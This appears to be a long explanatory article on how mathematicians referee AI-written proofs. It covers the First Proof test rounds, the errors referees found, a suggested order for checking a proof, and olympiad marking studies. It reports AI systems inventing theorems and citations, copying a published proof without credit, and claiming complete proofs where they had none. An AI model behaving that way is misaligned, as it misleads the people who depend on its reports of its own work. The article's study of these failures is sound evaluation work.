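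The disagreements resemble those in the studies of short undergraduate proofs, in which mathematicians agreed about outright mistakes and differed over omissions. All four solutions to Problem 7 were correct counterexamples, but the referees disagreed about every one. The solutions explained standard facts at length and left out some less standard arguments. One referee might call such an omission a gap, while another would fill it in without thinking.

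The editors had some discretion in these cases. For Problem 7, the referees gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus the same mix of recommendations: one "essentially flawless", one "minor" for citations and one "minor" for mathematics. The editors rated ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless but asked for minor revisions to Momus's, which used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect. Both solutions passed, so this did not affect the scores, but the distinction between the top two verdicts is less reliable than the one between passing and failing.

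The referees' agreement on which solutions passed and failed suggests that another panel would probably have given similar scores. However, all the referees of a solution could have missed the same error. The organizers could have estimated how often that happens by including some proofs with known errors without telling the referees, but the test included only the systems' own solutions.

### October: separate scores and a penalty for wrong answers

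The June verdicts did not distinguish an honest failure from a false claim of success. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, which depended on a theorem it had made up. The editors rejected both. The scoring therefore gave systems no incentive to admit failure, even though a false proof takes up much more of its readers' time than an admission does.

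First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the third round, which used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a solution could receive full marks for its mathematics and a negative mark for its citations. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 and again read the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

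According to Jiang and colleagues, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a declined problem scored 0. Two or three referees scored each submission. The organizers averaged their scores and counted the submission as correct if the average was at least 0.5.

| System | Main models | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | none besides itself | 10 | 7 |
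| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. MerLean, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra and a related model, solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so a harness can make a model's results worse. Humanize, the first entrant to use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. First Proof puts the cost of ProofCouncil at $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution, and that of GPT-6 Astra at $36, or about $5 per correct solution. In June, ProofCouncil cost $531 per pass and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $23.

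The effect of negative marking is easiest to see with a simplified version of the scale. Suppose that a correct proof always scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If a system has a proof that is correct with probability q, its expected score for submitting it is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This is positive only if q is more than 1/2, so the system should decline whenever its proof is more likely wrong than right. In June, a wrong answer and no answer both counted as failures, so it made sense to submit any proof with a chance of passing. If a wrong proof scored −L, the system should submit only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 9 would raise the threshold from 50% to 90%. A mathematician who would need several days to find an error might well prefer the stricter rule.

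However, the penalty for wrong answers affects only the scores. The figures that most people quote, such as 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, count only correct solutions, so a wrong answer counts the same as a declined one. Siege, the system provided by Anthropic, declined five problems. Guessing on those five could not have lowered its count of 3, and any correct guess would have raised it.

Because a system can decline a problem, its accuracy can also be measured over only the proofs it submits, which is what someone who receives a proof wants to know. Three of Siege's five submitted proofs were correct (60%), compared with 90% for ProofCouncil and 70% for GPT-6 Astra. Declining problems saved the referees some work but did not make Siege's submissions more reliable than those of the leading systems. Five proofs are too few to show much about how well Siege can judge its own work.

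Averaging scores can hide a disagreement between referees. If one referee gives a solution 1 and another gives it −1, it averages 0, the same as a declined problem. With three referees, two scores of 1 and one of −1 average 0.33, so one referee's objection can keep a solution from counting as correct.

Jiang and colleagues report averages that show full agreement among the referees in some cases. On two of the problems, four systems got the maximum average, which is possible only if every referee gave full marks. The referees agreed less about GPT-6 Astra's solution to a problem on geodesic boundaries, the only problem that ProofCouncil failed to solve. The solution averaged 0.67, so at least one referee gave it less than full marks, but it still counted as correct.

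### Six or seven in June?

When First Proof announced the October results, it said that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous round, in June. This matches the published verdicts for the OpenAI model, which went from 5 to 7. ProofCouncil scored 9 in October, so the statement implies a June score of 7, but the editors had passed only 6 of its solutions in that round.

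The missing point is almost certainly Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil had no solution because of the server errors. In their June report, Abouzaid and colleagues noted that ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. Since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 was essentially flawless, they found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned the same verdict. News reports also gave different scores. Castelvecchi gave the system 6 out of 10, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best result at "six or seven".

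Referees read and accepted six proofs, and by that count the improvement by October was three problems. Seven is a reasonable guess at how many problems the system could solve. With either figure, the difference between the rounds does not measure progress precisely, because the problems, the permitted length of the human proofs and the marking scheme all changed.

### Limits of the design

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of some larger collection, 9 correct answers out of 10 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and 7 out of 10 with a rate from about 35% to 93%. Comparing two systems on the same problems does not help much. In October, ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra did not, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil did not. If either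 system had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these four problems, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. The test is better at showing that a system can solve research problems at all than at ranking systems with similar scores.

Each problem had a clear statement and a human proof of at most 12 pages, and many were lemmas from longer papers. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do best when a problem closely resembled something in the literature. Williams told Castelvecchi that the problems no system solved in June tended to be further from published work but were not necessarily harder. So different problems of similar difficulty could have produced quite different scores.

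Checking these solutions was easier in one respect than checking a proof of an open problem, because each problem already had a human solution. At least some referees had read the human solutions, since they compared the AI solutions with them. A referee who knows the answer is yes can reject a proof that it is no without finding the error, whereas for an open problem the referee has to find the error or accept the result. The agreement among First Proof's referees may therefore overstate how well specialists would agree about a new result.

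The animal names hid which system had written a solution but not that an AI had written it, and several referees' reports refer to the author as an AI. The referees did not judge any human proofs under the same conditions, so the test cannot show whether knowing that the author was an AI affected their verdicts.

In June, the editors chose referees from names suggested by the problems' authors. This is a practical way to find the few people who can judge a specialized proof, and journals also depend on such knowledge. But the authors may suggest people who share their view of the problem and how to solve it. The authors' quick opinions also helped determine whether a solution got two referees or three. Problem 2's author seems to have refereed solutions to it, since one referee complained that a solution did not cite "mine", referring to a paper by that author.

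The short time for refereeing is a more serious concern. In June, 30 people made 100 recommendations, so each judged three or four solutions during the two-day meeting. Solutions could be up to 12 pages long, and Moskowitz writes that some correct ones took hours to decipher. Experts can find many errors in two days, particularly when they read several attempts at the same problem, but they can miss errors that other mathematicians find over months of reading and reusing a proof. First Proof published the June solutions and referee reports, so other mathematicians can continue checking the proofs.

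Companies whose systems were tested also helped to pay for the tests. The February round had no funding, but by June, First Proof had accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used company money to prepare the problems and assess the solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee. The editors received none of the money. Gilbert compares this to drug companies sponsoring research trials, and notes that trillions of dollars may depend on the bragging rights.

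Anonymity offers some protection here, because a referee who cannot tell which solution came from a donor cannot easily favor it. The June editors could tell, and they made the final decisions. But they published the referees' reports alongside their own reasons, and the referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass in only one of the 39 cases. That solution came from UCLA's harness, so the editors had little opportunity to change a donor's score without publicly contradicting their referees.

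## The errors referees found in AI proofs

The June referee reports show why each of the 22 rejected solutions failed. The table sorts these solutions by their main fault, based on the summaries in Abouzaid et al. Some would fit in more than one row. For instance, Momus's answer to Problem 2 misapplies a published theorem and also includes a statement that it is partial.

| Main fault | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Total |
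|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive step relies on a source that does not support it | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| The solution's own argument has a serious error or gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| The solution addresses a different statement, or tries to prove the opposite of the right answer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The solution admits to being incomplete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures are in the first row. At the hard part of the problem, the solution cited a source or appealed to standard arguments instead of giving a proof, and the literature did not contain the missing step.

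The prompt may have encouraged this. It required a complete proof or careful citation for every intermediate statement, and instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof. A model that cannot prove a step can still write something that looks like a citation. Scientific American reports that a basic language model, given an unsolved problem, tends to either say it is too hard or invent a solution or citation. But nobody tested a different prompt, and ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness, which called the same model in their own ways, each had a failure of this kind too.

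### Citations in place of the hard step

Problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that do not increase the area of any surface. The task is to prove that such a map can exist only if the side lengths of the boxes satisfy certain inequalities. ChatGPT's solution deduces this in a few easy steps from a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributes to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper exists and covers a closely related subject, but it does not contain the theorem. All three referees noticed that ChatGPT had made up a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem.

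A reader could have been suspicious without opening the paper, because Guth was unlikely to have set a problem he had already solved in print. For an ordinary claim, nobody has promised that the result is unpublished, so the only safe check is to look up the proposition.

Momus made up a definition in its solution to Problem 10, which asks for a proof that certain von Neumann algebras (infinite-dimensional relatives of algebras of matrices) have a property called proper proximality. The solution defines the property wrongly and cites a paper for the definition, so the rest of the proof is about a different property. The cited paper appeared before anyone had defined proper proximality for general algebras of the relevant type, so its date was enough to show that something was wrong. Readers seldom stop to check a definition, since there is nothing in it to prove.

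Misquoting a real theorem is harder to catch. Problem 5 is about a curve that changes shape at random over time, under diffusion, noise and an extra push wherever it crosses zero. The question is whether this process can have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over shapes that the process leaves unchanged. ChatGPT's solution correctly shows that one exists, which is fairly easy. Its argument that there is no other depends on a property called absolute continuity, which means that a process starting from a given shape has no chance of ending up in a set of shapes that has probability zero under the known invariant measure. The solution cites a result for this as if it held for every starting shape, but the result holds only for almost every starting shape, meaning all of them except a set that itself has probability zero.

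A much simpler system shows why the exception matters. Suppose a process has only two states, A and B, and never moves. One invariant measure puts all its probability on A. A process that starts at A stays there, so the property holds at A. This means it holds at almost every starting point, because B has probability zero under this measure. But putting all the probability on B gives a second invariant measure. A proof of uniqueness has to account for the exceptional set, since a second measure can put all its probability there.

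ChatGPT's solution called this property the "key point". According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a nonexpert would have had trouble isolating the error, since everything else needed for the conclusion was in place and the two versions differ by one word. ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem shows how much argument that word required. Its main lemma is a new estimate of the effect of the push, from which it derives absolute continuity by a classical route. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

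A citation can also fail when the claim is probably true. Problem 8 asks whether a symmetry of a matroid, a structure that generalizes linear independence, extends to a larger collection of geometric objects. Before the test, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote the problem, divided the proof into three stages: realizing that the answer is yes, constructing the extended symmetry, and verifying that the construction always produces objects of the right kind. They gave an advanced system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two stages and only a 40–50% chance of managing the third.

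In its solution, ProofCouncil stated as a fact from the literature that one of its formulas describes objects of a required kind. It gave two citations, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees believe the claim is true. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof and came up with some ideas, but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

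In a milder case, ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 cited a paper for the main technical result it needed without explaining how to apply that result to the problem. One referee wrote that the approach works, but that this is far from obvious and needs significant further argument. The solution received a verdict of major revisions rather than rejection because the rest of its strategy was coherent.

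### Testing claims with numbers

Some false claims can be disproved by putting numbers into them. Problem 3, on weighted sums, is an example that needs only school probability. Each weight has a biased coin that succeeds with probability p, and the sum is the total of the weights whose coins succeed. This sum must be at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

Try three weights of 1/3 with p = 0.4. One success gives a sum of 1/3, which is too small, and two successes give 2/3. So the sum reaches 0.4 only if two or three of the coins succeed, and the probability of that is

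3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ = 3(0.16) − 2(0.064) = 0.352

This is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails at p = 0.4. One set of weights is enough to disprove the inequality because it would have to hold for every set.

The same weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. The sum still needs two successes, which happen with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is less than p by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive in this range. Two weights of 1/2 rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both coins must succeed, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. Together, these examples exclude every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

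The same kind of test does not settle the case p = 0.3. Three equal weights give a probability of 0.657, four give 0.348 and seven give 0.353, all above 0.3. This is mild evidence that the inequality holds at p = 0.3, but there are infinitely many sets of weights, most of them unequal, so no number of successful tests would prove it. Neither ProofCouncil's solution nor the human one settles this case.

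A proof has to deal with all the weights at once. When p is 1/k for a whole number k, a short argument does so:

> We give each weight one of k colors at random. The totals for the colors add up to 1, so at least one color has a total of 1/k or more. No color is favored, so the chance that red is such a color is at least 1/k. Each weight is red with probability 1/k, independently of the others, so the red total has the same distribution as the sum in the problem.

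Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz had already proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where 1/2 is the one value above 1/3 that the examples could not exclude. Momus's solution copied their argument without citing them, and included the conjecture that the inequality holds for all weights only when p is 0 or a fraction 1/k. ProofCouncil's solution disproves this conjecture by proving the inequality for fractions 2/k with k at least 6, such as 2/7, which is not of the form 1/k.

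The UCLA harness correctly excluded the values above 1/3 and handled 1/2 and 1. For the rest it relied on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. The lemma is false, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. Checking the later deductions could not have revealed the error. In a proof with many lemmas, any result that depends on a false one is left unproved, even if its own argument is sound. Jiang and colleagues built this rule into a tool for analyzing manuscripts, which passes an error in a lemma on to the theorems and corollaries that rely on it.

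ChatGPT's solution to Problem 3 also used a comparison lemma, which was supposed to reduce sums with unequal weights to sums with equal ones. The cited sources do not contain it. This time the referees found fault with the lemma because even a slightly weakened version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and likely at least as hard as the difficult conjecture used in the human solution. A routine citation cannot establish a result that implies an open conjecture, so a reader can reject the citation without knowing whether the lemma is true. The rest of the solution, which derives the answer from this lemma and another unsupported one, is straightforward and appears to be correct.

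ProofCouncil came close to a better answer. The human solution links the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which says that if n is at least 4k, any n real numbers with a nonnegative sum have at least as many k-element subsets with nonnegative sums as there are ways to choose k − 1 things from n − 1. ProofCouncil's main criterion is an instance of this conjecture after trivial rescaling, but its solution does not mention the connection. If ProofCouncil had made it, it could have used the published partial result that the human solution relies on. In October, Jiang and colleagues reported that Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, had also reached only a partial answer.

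A change of scale is an even quicker test than a numerical example. The first page of Momus's solution to Problem 4 has two inequalities that compare the two boxes. One referee noticed that multiplying all the lengths by c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. The rescaled boxes still meet the problem's assumptions, because a map that does not increase areas can be rescaled along with the boxes, so the inequalities would have to hold for every c. But dividing both sides by c⁴ leaves a fixed number on the left and c times a fixed number on the right, so each inequality fails when c is either very large or very small, depending on which way it points.

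The inequalities that Guth asked for pass this test. One of them is

R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k · S₁ · S₂^(1/2) · S₃^(3/2) · S₄

where k is a constant and the other letters are the side lengths of the two boxes. The left side is a product of four lengths, and the exponents on the right, 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1, also add up to 4. Physicists do the same thing when they check that both sides of an equation have the same units. The test can only reject, since many false inequalities also have exponents that add up to 4.

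### Proofs of the wrong statement

The UCLA harness answered Problem 4 by proving a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts and does not help with the actual problem. The solution might have impressed a hurried reader because it is long, proves many things, and includes an estimate that also appears in the human solution. But it never uses that estimate to prove anything. A referee can reject the solution without reading the proof, by comparing the theorem it proves with the one in the problem. Both referees who assessed the same harness's answer to Problem 10 said that it also failed to address the question.

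Momus tried to prove false statements for Problems 1 and 8. Problem 1 asks whether a structure with certain properties exists, and one does. Momus argued that none does, and most of its solution verified an added hypothesis that the argument did not need. A careful reader could have checked several pages of this verification without learning anything about whether the conclusion was right.

Several solutions were conditional or partial without making this entirely clear. Momus's answer to Problem 9 is labeled as partial at the start, but much of the rest reads as if it were complete. For Problem 6, Momus split the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where Momus finished the proof with an unjustified claim. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 5 was clearer about what remained unproved. It listed conditions that would imply that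 there is only one invariant measure, and stated that it had not shown that any of them hold for the equation in question.

### Clear writing without a proof, and a proof without clear writing

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was generally clear, but it spent a long time on easy material and gave only one vague paragraph to the most important step. That paragraph said the claim followed by standard arguments and cited several books and papers. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the standard arguments are not sufficient, and the cited works are important in the field but not relevant to the claim. All the referees rejected the solution. To test a phrase like "by standard arguments", a reader has to name one of the arguments and try to carry it out. If the step is really standard, a specialist should be able to do this quickly.

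The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7 was badly written, but its mathematics was correct when the referees took the undefined word "admissible" to mean the condition given in the problem. The answer was too long, and one referee called it the most poorly written of the four solutions and the least like a mathematician's work. It also cited a textbook in a way that seemed to credit the book's author with a well-known theorem.

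In both cases the text left something out. A reader could find the meaning of "admissible" by looking back at the question, but the step missing from ChatGPT's solution was harder to supply, and it was the step that made the problem hard. How easily a reader can fill in an omission is a better guide to its seriousness than the quality of the surrounding prose.

Some of the other accepted solutions were also badly written. Both solutions to Problem 6 were essentially flawless, but one referee found the UCLA harness's version hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Another said that ChatGPT's version followed the strategy of the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 9 included a needless explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

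Halfway through its solution to Problem 1, ProofCouncil described its strategy for the rest of the proof. One referee thought this description was misleading at best and perhaps false. The details that followed were correct and did not depend on it. But mathematicians who read for the main idea rely on such passages, so they could have rejected a valid proof or accepted it for the wrong reason.

### Borrowed proofs in Problem 2

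Problem 2 comes from a question about paper Möbius bands, which you can make by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In a 2025 paper, Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved a 1977 conjecture that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he changed the question so that the band consists of flat triangles that the map placing the band in space may distort in a specified way. A system could not just cite his theorem, so it would have to find a new proof, or recognize that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

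Three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could do this fairly quickly, and that someone who did not might need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. So whether a solution draws on his paper greatly affects what it shows about the system, though not whether the proof is valid.

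The systems gave him little or no credit. ProofCouncil's solution follows his paper line by line in places and reuses his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even the labels B, T, D and H, but does not cite him. The UCLA harness's solution slightly disguises the same argument but keeps the labels. Its bibliography lists two older papers on Möbius bands and omits his. ChatGPT's solution would pass a check for his name in the bibliography, but it cites him only as background for the second half, although the first half is the part that closely follows his work.

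ChatGPT's solution also wrongly credits Michael Sadowsky with a smooth version of the band. Sadowsky's construction has a continuous first derivative but is not smooth in the stronger sense the solution needed. Halpern and Weaver gave the first band that is, in 1977. The referees did not lower their verdict, because the reference would be easy to correct.

Momus's solution misapplies Schwartz's theorem by treating it as if it covered any band of the relevant type. The theorem applies only to maps that preserve distances within the paper, which the maps in Problem 2 do not. The other three solutions are mathematically valid but use someone else's ideas without proper acknowledgment.

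All three still passed with minor revisions under the editors' rule on citations, which was more lenient than a journal's would be. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the copying in ProofCouncil's solution would probably have led to immediate rejection if a person had submitted it. Lauren Williams told Scientific American, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism," referring to the missing citations in the June round.

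Referees found missing citations in Problem 1 as well as Problem 2. They complained that the UCLA harness and ChatGPT had not mentioned the work of Dan Turetsky, who used a similar technique in a paper whose title shares keywords with the problem. They could not be sure that the systems had used his work. One referee added that an expert in this literature could solve the problem in a few hours, although its authors had needed several days to find their example. An uncited source can therefore make a result look more original and harder to obtain than it was.

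The first half of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 was copied, but the second half contained a construction that was new to the referees, a band built from six triangles. It surprised them, and it impressed them once they had worked it out without a picture. They would have missed it if they had judged the whole solution by its first half.

### What had changed by October

Citations improved between June and October. In June, the referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and in six of ProofCouncil's nine. First Proof reported that in the October round, reviewers found the citations inadequate in six of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and three of ProofCouncil's ten. The comparison is rough, because a solution with one flagged reference might still have adequate citations overall. Models still often fail to credit earlier work, particularly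 when they work without a harness to check their references.

Invalid proofs have also become rarer, at least from the strongest systems. ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model together produced eight failing solutions in June and four in October. The scores for correctness and attribution do not show whether the remaining failures came from invented theorems, misquoted theorems or mistakes in the systems' own arguments. Better citations ought to have reduced the first two kinds, which accounted for many of the June failures, but that is a guess.

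Weaker systems still make serious mistakes. Humanize solved none of the October problems, and reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Mathematicians who receive an unsolicited proof often don't know which system wrote it or how thoroughly it has been checked, so they still have reason to look for all the kinds of error seen in June.

### An order for checking a proof

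The June cases suggest starting with checks that are quick and can sink the whole proof, and leaving the slow ones until later.

1. Check the statement. Write down what the problem requires, and compare it with what the solution finally proves and with the definitions it uses. When Jiang and colleagues translate problems into formal language, their system looks for changed domains, added hypotheses, omitted cases and weakened conclusions, and these are worth looking for in ordinary prose as well. This check alone would have stopped seven of the 22 failures in June: the two that proved something else, the four that admitted to being incomplete, and the one with the made-up definition.
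2. Find the crux, meaning the step that deals with whatever makes the problem hard. It is often where a detailed argument suddenly becomes brief. If a solution breaks an object into pieces and handles each one separately, look for the argument that puts them back together. A solution with no identifiable crux has probably not solved the problem, unless the problem was easier than it looked.
3. Look up the results that the crux relies on. Open the source and compare its assumptions, its exact conclusion, and words such as "every" and "almost every" with what the solution needs. The other eight failures in the first row of the table depended on sources in this way.
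4. Try small cases. Put simple numbers into the important lemmas, take extreme values, and change the scale. The false inequalities in Problem 4 would have failed within minutes. If a cited paper is hard to get hold of, it makes sense to do this first.
5. Read the routine steps line by line. This takes longest, and AI solutions tend to handle such steps carefully, so it should come last. It is still necessary, since a wrong sign in a tedious calculation can invalidate a proof whose main idea is right.

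A referee who finds that a proof's key step relies on an invented theorem doesn't need to read the rest. Checking every line in order may mean spending a day on routine algebra before reaching that step. The first four checks can only reject a proof, so a proof that passes them still needs a full reading.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on open problems in the theoretical sciences, gives similar instructions to the AI models that evaluate solutions. The models start with what the problem requires, then check assumptions, quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"), decisive steps and supporting computations. They must judge the argument as written, without filling in a missing lemma. First Proof did not compare orders of reading, so it is not known how much time either procedure saves.

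People would find the rule about missing lemmas harder to follow, and applying it to every small omission would make refereeing far too strict. As a workable compromise, referees could write down any argument they had to supply. Editors could then see whether one line filled the gap or whether, as with ProofCouncil's "fact" in Problem 8, specialists discussed it at length without finding a proof.

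## AI proofs marked on a points scale

Refereeing is slow, so First Proof could test each system on only ten problems per round. Other researchers have had experts mark hundreds or thousands of AI proofs, mostly for problems from olympiads, which are mathematics contests for school students. The most prestigious is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

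### From a proof to a mark

A marking scheme lists the main steps of the expected proof and gives points for each. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most olympiad solutions either are essentially correct and get 5 to 7 points, or leave the problem unsolved and get 0 to 2. The paper's guidelines give 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect solution with some relevant results, and 0 for anything worse. Markers could also give any whole number in between.

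*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). In the problem, P is a polynomial with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Its degree is greater than a positive integer k, and every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to 0. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

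The case k = 2 shows the idea:

> Suppose all the roots are real. There are at least three, say r, s and t, all different and none equal to 0. Then (x − r)(x − s) = x² − (r + s)x + rs divides P. Only its middle coefficient can be 0, so r + s = 0. Similarly, r + t = 0, so s = t, which is a contradiction.

The general proof follows a similar plan, and the scheme divides the points like this:

| Step | Points |
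|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a polynomial with k + 1 roots | 1 |
| Leave out one root at a time to get k + 1 divisors, and show that two of them have a 0 in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that the polynomial formed from the remaining k − 1 roots has two neighboring coefficients equal to 0 | 2 |
| Prove that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and different | 2 |

A solution that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points. One with a mistake in the proof of the last claim gets at most 5, and one with a minor gap loses a point. Solutions get no points for checking specific examples or for stating theorems without using them.

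An invalid proof can earn 5 points out of 7, which makes average marks hard to interpret. An average of 3 could mean that three solutions in every seven were perfect and the rest scored 0, or that every solution stopped after the second step and earned 3. A pass rate is closer to a referee's verdict. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, counts a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass.

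Even a solution with a high score can contain a false statement. Luong and colleagues describe a solution whose "Key Lemma" was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma was easy to prove. The marker treated this as a repairable error and gave the solution 6 points.

### The 2025 USA olympiad

By early 2025, the leading models could match top contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could also write proofs. They began testing within hours of the release of the six USAMO problems and later added newer models. In all, 11 models attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions.

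The four markers had each been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution. The USAMO does not publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the team checked solutions from a problem-solving forum and used them to write its own marking schemes.

The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.3, and seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or less. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven models earned full marks. The most common faults were in the logic. Some models called a crucial step trivial instead of proving it, and others asserted that a pattern in small cases always held. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have.

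These scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO. A jury of AI models marked the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. The problems and the marking differed from the year before, but neither difference could plausibly explain a rise from 30% to 98%.

### Who marked the IMO solutions

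In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own. The marks covered only the written solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped. Emily Riehl, who wrote the article, added that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate best, which a student cannot do. In a parallel test by MathArena, none of the five publicly available models produced a completely correct solution.

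The arrangements for 2026 were more formal. After the students had finished, companies received the problems and had to return solutions within a time limit, without human help. The IMO's organizers then graded the solutions. Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students got a perfect score.

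*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that got 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, without internet access, a proof assistant or any other tools. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and 1 point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own AI checkers had given its solutions to those two problems higher marks. The system continued working after the deadline and found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 points, but they did not have the official marking scheme.

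The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for four other AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents marked these solutions and much of the press treated all six perfect scores as equivalent. The four systems may well have solved every problem, but no official grader confirmed it.

Two university-level contests in 2025 came closer to testing whether markers treat AI proofs differently. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the MathArena team entered AI solutions in the Miklós Schweitzer competition, whose jury did not know that an AI had written them, and in the Putnam competition, whose jury did. Comparing the marks would not show whether knowing made a difference, because the contests set different problems. The Miklós Schweitzer entry does show that an official jury can mark AI proofs without knowing that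 an AI wrote them, whereas First Proof's referees knew.

### A right answer without a valid proof

Luong and colleagues give an example of a model reaching the right answer by invalid reasoning. The problem is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for every x. OpenAI's o3 started by trying a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting this into the equation gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so b is 0 and a is either 5 or −4. Since g is increasing, a must be 5. The model then stated that g(x) = 5x was the only solution.

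That is the right answer, but o3 had shown only that no other *straight line* works. Ruling out curves takes a different argument:

> Setting x = 0 gives g(g(0)) = g(0). A strictly increasing function never repeats a value, so g(0) = 0, and both g and its inverse keep positive numbers positive. Applying g repeatedly to any positive x, forwards and backwards, gives a sequence in which each term equals the previous term plus 20 times the one before that. The nth term is therefore A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ for some A and B. Going backwards, the second part shrinks more slowly than the first, so if B were not 0, the terms would eventually alternate in sign. But they are all positive, so B = 0 and g(x) = 5x. The same argument works for negative x.

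A test that checks only the final answer would give o3 full credit, whereas an olympiad marker would give it few points or none.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach the right answer with an invalid proof. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models of 1,010 problems, about 84% of them at high school level. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience labeled the proofs correct or incorrect, without giving points. For 112 problems with a definite final answer, the team kept only solutions that got the answer right and had the judges check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a valid proof. The two models had similar final-answer scores despite this difference.

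The models reported that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the collection, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Even o3, which also had the widest gap between answers and proofs, gave a false proof more often than it reported failure.

### What a pass rate depends on

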